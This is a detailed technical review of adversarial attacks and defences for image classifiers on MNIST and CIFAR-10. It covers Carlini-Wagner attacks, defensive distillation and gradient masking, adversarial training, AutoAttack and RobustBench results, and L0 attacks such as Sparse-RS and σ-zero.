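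Each of the three CW attacks beats the other two under its own distance but does much worse under at least one other distance. On CIFAR-10, CW0 alters 1.9% of the pixels, but its largest change to a pixel is 54 times that of CW∞.

The CW distances here are also larger than necessary. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was over 97% for all of these attacks. With κ = 0, an attack would stop where the target and another class were almost tied, and neither could have a confidence much above 50%. The attacks must therefore have used a κ above 0. This helps explain why, on MNIST, CW∞ needed 0.251 here but only 0.16 in the original comparison, and why CW0 seems no better than JSMA. JSMA's average also leaves out the 29% of images on which it failed, which were probably the harder ones. With the least likely class as the target, JSMA succeeded on only 48% of the MNIST images, while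 CW0 succeeded on all of them.

The CW attacks are accurate but slow. CW∞ took about 1,000 times as long as iterated FGSM on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had estimated a factor of only 10 for their own code, but did not publish exact times because they had parallelised only some of the attacks.

### Rounding to 256 levels

An average change of 0.16 on MNIST is about 41 of the 256 brightness levels in a saved image, so rounding to whole levels makes little difference. On CIFAR-10, the average CW∞ change is just over three levels.

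Rounding moves each value by up to half a level. Random rounding errors across all the values in a CIFAR-10 image have a combined L2 length of about 0.06, almost a fifth of the average CW2 perturbation. On MNIST, they are about 2% of the average CW2 perturbation. Even small errors can stop an example with κ = 0 from working, because it lies almost on the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner counted successes only after rounding, and their pixel-by-pixel repair never failed. Evaluating an attack without rounding could give distances that no real image file achieves.

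Coarser rounding undoes many more attacks, and the effect depends strongly on the distance. *Feature Squeezing* rounded the adversarial images from its comparison to 2 levels on MNIST and 16 levels per colour on CIFAR-10, then classified them again. The attacks did not account for this rounding. The table gives the share of images classified correctly before and after rounding.

| Attack | MNIST, before → after | CIFAR-10, before → after |
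|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54% → 92% | 15% → 21% |
| Iterated FGSM | 9% → 87% | 8% → 29% |
| CW∞ | 0% → 100% | 0% → 69% |
| CW2 | 0% → 83% | 0% → 84% |
| CW0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 7% |
| JSMA | 27% → 50% | 0% → 23% |

On MNIST, the CW∞ changes were too small to move most pixels past the midpoint, so rounding removed nearly all of the perturbation. CW0 turned its chosen pixels almost fully black or white, so rounding did not undo the changes. On CIFAR-10, 16 levels are 0.067 apart, so a change of 0.012 crosses a rounding threshold for only about one value in five.

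Iterated FGSM made smaller changes than CW∞ on CIFAR-10, yet rounding corrected fewer than half as many of its images, so the size of the changes doesn't explain every row. Iterated FGSM uses its whole budget to raise the loss, so its examples may lie farther past the boundary and stay misclassified after rounding removes part of the perturbation. An attacker who knows about the rounding can also plan for it. With two levels, for example, changing a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 makes it round to white instead of black.

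## Why the attacks fail on defensively distilled networks

Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers, made L-BFGS, FGSM and JSMA fail almost completely. The adversarial examples still existed, and in some cases dividing the logits by a constant was enough for the attacks to find them.

### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one on its outputs. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size instead. They also divided the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

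$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the outputs. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give outputs of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 at T = 10. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at T, and save its outputs as soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
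3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to stop the network from fitting the training images too closely, so that its outputs would change less around each image. They tested this with the softmax version of JSMA, which they allowed to change at most 112 inputs. For each network, they attacked 100 test images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels.

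| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On MNIST, defensive distillation cut the attack success rate from about 95% to 0.5%, which made the defence look very strong. Test accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every distillation temperature.

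The row for T = 1 suggests that the soft labels contributed little to the resistance. That network also learned from soft labels, but without a raised temperature, and JSMA worked about as well on it as on an undistilled network. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, later trained a single network at a high temperature without a teacher, set T to 1 afterwards, and found similar resistance on both datasets.

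Papernot and colleagues also reported that the average share of pixels an attacker had to alter on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But JSMA could alter at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image, and it almost always reached that limit without succeeding. The 14.08% figure therefore probably reflects where the attack stopped rather than how far away the adversarial examples were.

### How the gradient disappears

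During training at T = 100, the softmax receives logits divided by 100. To produce confident outputs, the network learns logits about 100 times as large, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits for an MNIST image summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

Logits of this size saturate the softmax. With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters:

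| Logit gap | Output for the correct class | Output for the other class | Slope of either output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 500 | 1 to within 10⁻²¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |

The slope is how much the output changes per unit change in the gap. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so at a gap of 500 the computer stores the outputs as exactly 1 and 0 and the slope as 0. The gradient of the outputs then gives an attack no direction in which to change the image.

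Papernot and colleagues measured this effect. On the CIFAR-10 network distilled at T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. They concluded instead that distillation had made the network smoother and therefore harder to fool. Their analysis shows that raising T shrinks the gradient if the logits stay fixed, but in training the logits grow with T.

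A tiny slope at the image also doesn't show that the decision boundary is far away. Suppose the logit gap is 5 and an attacker can lower it by 1 for every 0.1 of L2 distance, so the label changes at a distance of 0.5. If we multiply all the logits by 100, the gap is 500 and falls by 100 for every 0.1, so the label still changes at 0.5. Scaling the logits doesn't change any label, so it can't remove any adversarial examples.

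### How each attack fails

**L-BFGS** needs the gradient of the loss to choose its first step. Carlini and Wagner found that this gradient was almost always zero on distilled networks, so the optimiser stopped without making progress. DeepFool failed for the same reason. L-BFGS worked again when they replaced cross-entropy with their own objective, which uses the logits directly. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also prevents the gradient from vanishing.

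JSMA-F, the version Papernot and colleagues used in their test, ranks pixels by the derivatives of the softmax outputs. If those derivatives all round to zero, no pair of pixels has a positive effect on the target, and the attack ends without changing any pixels.

**JSMA-Z** uses the logits, so its derivatives don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute its failure to giving classes with negligible outputs as much weight as likely ones. It has this weakness on ordinary networks too, but they argue that distillation makes it worse by enlarging the logits.

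Larger logits alone can't explain why JSMA-Z fails more often on distilled networks. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100, so the same pairs of pixels qualify and keep the same ranking. Distillation must also change how the logits vary relative to one another.

FGSM ignores the size of the gradient entries, but it can't change a pixel whose entry has rounded to zero. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images with an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% with a network distilled at T = 100.

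Carlini and Wagner write that distillation remained effective against FGSM even when the logits were divided by T, and that they couldn't explain why. If the distilled logits were simply 100 times the ordinary ones, the division would restore the ordinary gradient and FGSM would work as before. Distillation may also curve the loss enough that FGSM's single straight step fails. Alternatively, the reported failures may have occurred without the division, since Carlini and Wagner cite Papernot and McDaniel's report for the result and that report doesn't mention dividing the logits.

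### Targeted and untargeted gradients

Katzir and Elovici offer a partial explanation. They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart and distilled it at T = 30. Untargeted FGSM failed on most images while targeted FGSM succeeded, even though with two classes there is only one wrong label that either version can produce.

The difference comes from the label used in the loss. When the loss uses the correct label, the logit derivatives round to zero once the softmax saturates. When it uses the target label, the derivative for the target's logit is the target's softmax output minus 1, or about −1, so the attacker has a strong gradient to follow.

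This account doesn't explain why rescaling would fail to help FGSM. It also seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's tests, in which targeted attacks based on cross-entropy failed too. The conflict could come from how a program computes the loss. If it rounds the target's output to 0 before taking the logarithm, the loss is infinite and has no usable derivative. If it computes the output and its logarithm in one formula, the derivative is −1.

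Katzir and Elovici conclude that distillation can completely protect against untargeted attacks, but an attacker who would accept any wrong label can run a targeted attack for each one. They also argue that blocking targeted attacks would require a network that can't learn, because these attacks use the same kind of gradient as training. But a defence doesn't have to remove the gradient if the network has no adversarial example within the allowed distance.

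### Attacks that succeed

Papernot and colleagues had written that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, exploited that knowledge by changing JSMA in three ways. They divided the logits by T and took derivatives of the resulting softmax outputs, scored pixels by α − β instead of −αβ, and chose one pixel at a time. With softmax outputs, α − β ranks single pixels in the same order as JSMA-F does, so the division by T matters most.

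This attack reached the target label in 96.4% of attempts on an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, altering 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and altered 45 pixels on average. Because the attack had been adjusted for distilled networks, these figures don't show that distillation makes a network easier to fool, but they seriously weaken the original claim that distillation protects against adversarial examples.

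The CW attacks, which use an objective based on logits, succeeded on every image. The table compares their average distances when the target is a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| CW2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CW∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. The distances rose by 12% to 25% on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they rose by 82% for L2 and 77% for L-infinity, which is hard to describe as negligible. Even so, the L-infinity distance on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.023, or about six brightness steps. The increases may also overstate the gain in robustness, because the distances are upper bounds and the distilled network may just be harder to search.

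The best-case CW∞ distance of 0.002 in their results for the distilled CIFAR-10 network is probably a misprint. It is half a brightness step, but the attack rounds to whole steps, so every successful change to a correctly classified image is at least 0.004.

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the average distance between the original images and CW2's adversarial examples hardly depended on temperature, with a correlation of −0.05.

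### Transferring high-confidence examples

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and giving them to the distilled one. Katzir and Elovici describe an earlier experiment in which FGSM examples made on an undistilled network fooled a distilled network on most images. FGSM can therefore find perturbations that work on a distilled network if it computes the gradient on an undistilled one.

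Minimum-distance examples transfer poorly, so Carlini and Wagner moved theirs farther past the first network's decision boundary. They did this by raising κ, the minimum amount by which the target label's logit must exceed every other logit in CW2. At κ = 20, the first network's softmax output for the target is at least e²⁰ (about 485 million) times its output for any other class.

They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training images. The share of examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. Then they trained the second network with defensive distillation at T = 100. The examples still transferred, but the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

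Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. A higher κ requires a larger perturbation, so the test is better at exposing a false claim of robustness than at measuring the minimum distance. The test also works when a defence blocks gradients completely.

### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist close to the original inputs. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the inventors of the defence, accepts that distillation destroys the gradients FGSM and JSMA rely on instead of reducing the network's errors.

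Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for the same problem in newer defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They distinguish three kinds and give a remedy for each:

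- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because part of the defence has no derivative or is numerically unstable. The attacker runs the defence as usual but uses the derivative of a smooth approximation. This technique is known as BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation).
- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random changes to the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
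- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it. The attacker searches over different variables to avoid differentiating through the whole computation.

Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, shatters gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, the defence's inventors reported a robust accuracy of 50%, or 80% when they also trained on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30% by replacing the steps with a smooth ramp. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust.

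They list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on distance still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples within the budget that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

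The published tests of thermometer encoding already showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Defensively distilled networks show the same sign, since transferred examples fool them but white-box FGSM and JSMA do not.

Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case. A network with catastrophic overfitting resists FGSM but not PGD, so the iterated attack does better, as expected, even though the single-step gradient is misleading. A weak attack can also produce a false alarm. Targeted FGSM failed on many images at every ε, even against ordinary, undefended networks.

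Gradient masking still occurs in recent defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. With one, Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD but 48.76% under black-box PGD. When the attack used an approximate gradient from a second network, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found a problem much like distillation's in networks that classify marks on ballots. The networks often output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and floating-point rounding made the gradients zero. A modified loss based on logit differences overcame this problem. For another of the networks, an iterated attack's success rate did not consistently rise with the budget, which is also on Athalye and colleagues' list.

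The literature review *Auto-ART* (2026) adds two causes of misleading results. One is the choice of settings in TRADES, a form of adversarial training, which can lead researchers to overestimate robustness. The other is incorrect differentiation through defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The review finds no single procedure that detects gradient masking in every kind of system.

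## Robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under each distance

Tests of defended networks usually report robust accuracy at a fixed budget rather than an average distance. Let dᵢ be the distance from test image i to its nearest adversarial example, with dᵢ = 0 if the network already mislabels the image. For N test images, the robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share whose distance exceeds ε:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{i : d_i > \varepsilon\}}{N}$$

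The table applies this to two imaginary networks and five images, A to E, using L-infinity distances.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean distance | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.042 | 40% | 20% |
| Network 2 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 80% | 0% |

Network 1 has the larger mean distance. Network 2 has twice network 1's robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), but its robust accuracy is zero at a budget of 0.1. A ranking of networks can therefore depend on the budget.

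In practice, nobody knows the true distances. If the closest adversarial example an attack found for image C were at 0.04 instead of 0.03, network 1 would appear to have a robust accuracy of 60%. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose if the attack is weak or the network has masked gradients.

### The customary budgets

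The usual L-infinity budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used both in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and later work largely kept them. Mądry and colleagues chose L-infinity because Goodfellow and colleagues had already studied it, and left fuller measures of visual similarity to future research.

On MNIST, the budget can't be much larger. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is correct for only about a tenth of the digits. Mądry and colleagues use this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 but had tested its defence only with FGSM.

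*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) repeated the MNIST training at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that it failed above 0.3. The paper attributes the failure to such large changes being clearly visible. That doesn't fully explain the failure at 0.4, because a black pixel could rise only to 0.4 and a white one fall only to 0.6, so a network could still tell them apart. The training method may have failed to find such a network.

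The customary L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which Ilyas and colleagues also used. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, ranks CIFAR-10 models under the two most studied distances, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. The L2 ball of radius 0.5 has a smaller volume than the 8/255 cube, which has the same volume as an L2 ball of radius about 0.84.

L0 has no agreed budget, so robust accuracies under it are often not comparable across papers. Papernot and colleagues let JSMA change 112 MNIST pixels, while Schott and colleagues used a threshold of 12 in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. *LP-BFGS attack* allowed 20 pixels to change in its CIFAR-10 experiment.

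### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

Mądry and colleagues described attack and defence with one formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation in S when the weights θ are fixed. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses θ to keep this worst-case loss low on average. FGSM approximates the inner maximum in one step, and PGD, its iterated version, uses many steps.

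In each round of training, the defender runs PGD on a batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and moves the weights to lower that loss. Danskin's theorem justifies computing the gradient this way. If the loss is smooth and a single perturbation δ* maximises it, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the ordinary gradient with δ held at δ*, so the defender can ignore how δ* would shift as the weights change.

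Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, since ReLUs aren't differentiable at zero and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The worst-case loss still fell steadily during training. If the true inner maximum is low enough for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it. A low loss under PGD doesn't prove this, because PGD may have missed a worse perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues' evidence for trusting PGD came from running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on first derivatives would find much better maxima, though they acknowledged that a few isolated ones with a much higher loss could still exist.

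Robust training also needed larger networks. A small MNIST network that could learn the digits with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. A boundary that keeps a whole cube around each image on the correct side can be much more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves.

### FGSM and PGD on the same networks

The table gives the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for their adversarially trained networks.

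| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's objective | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Testing with FGSM overstated robust accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on MNIST and 10.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with the strongest PGD run. FGSM reduced MNIST accuracy by 3.2 points, about a third of the 9.5-point drop under PGD. More PGD steps and restarts kept lowering MNIST accuracy, which suggests that even the 89.3% from the strongest run was somewhat too high.

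Adversarial training was still a large improvement. FGSM cut accuracy to 6.4% on an MNIST network with the same architecture but ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the wide network's accuracy on unmodified images by about 8 points, from 95.2% with ordinary training.

The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. RobustBench lists a model from this paper with a robust accuracy of 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks, less than 2 points below the 2017 figure. The listed model's ordinary accuracy is 87.14%, compared with 87.3% in the paper, so it may not be the same network.

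### AutoAttack

The stronger set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It takes large steps at first, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point so far.
- **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a loss based on ratios of logit differences.
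- **FAB** looks for the closest adversarial example. Like DeepFool, it steps to the boundary of a linear approximation, but it also pulls the search back towards the original image.
- **Square Attack** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it.

The DLR loss addresses the problem that defeated the early attacks on distilled networks. For correct class y, it is

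$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. If defensive distillation multiplied every logit by 100, the loss would still be −0.5, while the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero. The loss becomes positive when another class overtakes the correct one.

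Combining attacks helps because they fail on different images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in *RobustBench* on 50 CIFAR-10 images and a defended network that labels 46 of them correctly. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 correct, or 58%. APGD-CE leaves 27, and APGD-DLR succeeds on one of those, lowering robust accuracy to 52%. Fifty images are too few to measure the network's robustness precisely, but every attack ran on the same images, so the drop does not come from a difference in samples.

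According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and measured a lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, often by more than 10 points. On some networks, FAB and Square Attack may add nothing to the two APGD attacks. Pan found that they fooled his adversarially trained networks on no images where the APGD attacks had failed.

FGSM still appears in new papers, though seldom alone. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports it next to PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The paper also gives an ensemble accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack except AutoAttack, which is reported separately. Including FGSM can only lower the ensemble accuracy or leave it unchanged.

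Results depend on the implementation as well as the attack. In AttackBench, a comparison by Cinà and colleagues of over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, only a few attacks consistently beat the rest. Many implementations had bugs that kept them from finding better solutions or from running at all. Under L-infinity, iterated FGSM scored far higher than the single-step version, so most of FGSM's weakness comes from taking only one step.

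### The best results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench lists AutoAttack's result next to the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. The table shows selected L-infinity entries at 8/255 as of April 2026.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | **73.71%** |
| The same with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
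| RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Mądry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' network. The leading network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. The last row is expected, because CW∞ needed less than half this budget on average to fool an ordinary network.

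AutoAttack can also overstate robustness, especially for defences with unusual components, which is why the last column matters. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, seems to add 1 to 1.6 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack to the networks it modifies. But when attackers replaced its derivative with a smooth approximation, both modified networks did worse than the originals. The neural ODE lost 7 points to adversarial examples that attackers had made on the network it was based on.

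Croce and colleagues try to limit this problem by admitting only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, are deterministic, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these conditions often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much. The conditions match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients fairly closely. Croce and colleagues also welcome attacks designed for a particular defence, because researchers might otherwise tune new defences to AutoAttack.

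The robust accuracy of one small network on the list is known to within a very narrow range. A formal proof guarantees at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack lowers the network's accuracy to 32.64%. However, its accuracy without an attack is only 44.73%, so proofs at this budget have come with a large loss of accuracy on unperturbed images.

Under L2 at a budget of 0.5, the best robust accuracy is 84.97%, according to a copy of the RobustBench documentation on Ecosyste.ms that includes models up to 2024. The network, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), was trained on generated images and labels 95.54% of unaltered images correctly. A MeanSparse network is second at 84.33%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) ranks the same MeanSparse network first, at 87.28%, but he uses only AutoAttack's results.

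The higher L2 figure doesn't mean that networks resist L2 attacks better, because the L2 budget covers a smaller volume. The rankings may also be out of date, since in July 2026 Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024.

He also estimates how much making a network robust lowers its ordinary accuracy. Where he could find a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture, the defended CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate than their undefended counterparts in the L-infinity ranking and 4.0 points less accurate in the L2 ranking. The L2 comparison uses only nine networks.

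### Sparse-RS and σ-zero

RobustBench has no L0 ranking, partly because good L0 attacks took longer to develop. An attacker can't try all of the roughly 10²⁶ ways to choose 12 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and the count of altered pixels has no useful gradient.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dispensed with gradients. With a budget of k pixels, the attack works roughly as follows:

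1. Choose k pixels at random and give each an extreme colour, with every colour value at 0 or 1.
2. Return a few of them to their original values, choose the same number of new pixels, and give those random extreme colours.
3. Keep the swap if it moves the network's output closer to a wrong label. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the search continues.

Sparse-RS never changes more pixels than the budget allows, so it doesn't need to differentiate the number of changed pixels. Unlike JSMA, it tests the full change to a pixel instead of relying on the gradient with respect to that pixel, and it can restore the pixel if changing it doesn't help.

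Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, outperformed every earlier L0 attack it was compared with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including white-box attacks. The more likely explanation is that the white-box L0 attacks were weak, since the result held on several different models. Gradient masking can also let a black-box attack beat white-box ones.

*σ-zero* (2024) goes back to gradients and replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

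$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma > 0$$

An unchanged entry contributes 0, and a large change contributes almost 1. The slope for each entry is 2σδᵢ/(δᵢ² + σ)². With σ = 0.001, the values are:

| Change to the entry | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |

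Gradient descent on this sum pushes the smallest changes towards zero and hardly affects the large ones, whereas an L2 penalty shrinks the largest changes most. σ-zero first searches for an adversarial example, then lowers the approximate count, and resumes the search whenever the model's label becomes correct again. It also sets entries below a threshold to exactly zero, because an entry of 0.001 would still count as altered.

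Few L0 results exist for defended networks, and they depend on the attack. On the MNIST network that Combey and colleagues trained on JSMA examples, Taylor JSMA produced the target class in 85% of attempts. An image counts as robust only if the attack fails for all nine target classes, so the network's robust accuracy is at most about 15% when up to 112 pixels can be changed. Taylor JSMA dates from 2020, and a newer attack such as Sparse-PGD could lower that figure.

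### Why resistance under L-infinity doesn't carry over

On MNIST, rounding every pixel to black or white undoes most perturbations within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but it does not undo an L0 attack that turns pixels fully black or white. A black pixel must change by just over 0.5 to round to white. An L2 budget of 1.5 therefore allows eight such changes, because each adds slightly more than 0.25 to the squared distance, which can be at most 1.5² = 2.25.

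Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training had produced filters that act as thresholds in the first layer of their MNIST network. Their tests also suggested good resistance to L2 attacks, even at a distance of 4.5, where they noted that the altered digits could confuse a person. That result is hard to believe for a network that thresholds its input, because an L2 distance of 4.5 allows about 80 pixels to cross the midpoint, and CW0 had fooled an undefended network by changing 16.

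The PGD attack in that test probably failed because the thresholds hid the gradient. A filter that outputs zero until a pixel reaches 0.3 has a slope of zero at a black pixel, so PGD has no gradient to follow in brightening it. Schott and colleagues also used attacks that need no gradients and found the network highly susceptible under L2. Under L0 it was less robust than an undefended network, and even under L-infinity it was not much more robust than simple rounding.

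Their own model, ABS (analysis by synthesis), learns a separate generator for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for the closest image that each generator can produce and picks the digit whose generator fits the input best. They reported strong resistance to attacks under all three distances, although for L-infinity they relied on a version that rounds the pixels. The search makes classification slow, and RobustBench excludes models that use this kind of optimisation loop.

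### Training against several distances

A defender can include several distances in the minimax problem by letting the attacker choose any perturbation that fits at least one budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S_0 \cup S_2 \cup S_\infty} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Different distances can favour different features. For example, suppose images of 17 pixels fall into two classes. In one class, the first pixel is 0.9 and the other 16 are each 0.6. In the other class, the first pixel is 0.1 and the other 16 are each 0.4. One linear classifier uses only the first pixel, and another adds up the other 16, which differ less between the classes.

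| Classifier | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | Pixels needed under L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sum of the 16 faint pixels | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

The strong pixel is better against L-infinity attacks because a small change can't reverse it, while the faint pixels are better against L0 attacks because no single one determines the label. A classifier can combine them, with weight v on the strong pixel and weight 1 on each faint pixel. To withstand any change to the strong pixel, it needs 0.9v < 0.4v + 1.6, so v must be below 3.2. Its L-infinity distance is then below 0.15, so it can't resist one-pixel changes and also match the first classifier's distance of 0.4.

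In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a trade-off must exist for a similar artificial dataset with one strong feature and many weak ones. They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several kinds of perturbation at once, using either the most damaging one for each image or the average loss over all of them. None of these networks was as robust as networks trained against each kind separately. On MNIST, training against L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L-infinity together reached only about 50% robust accuracy.

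"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" traces the poor robust accuracy of MNIST networks trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together to gradient masking, not to an unavoidable conflict between the distances. The networks had learned thresholds that resist L-infinity attacks but hide the gradients that L1 and L2 training needs. Training with a better attack might therefore raise the accuracy.

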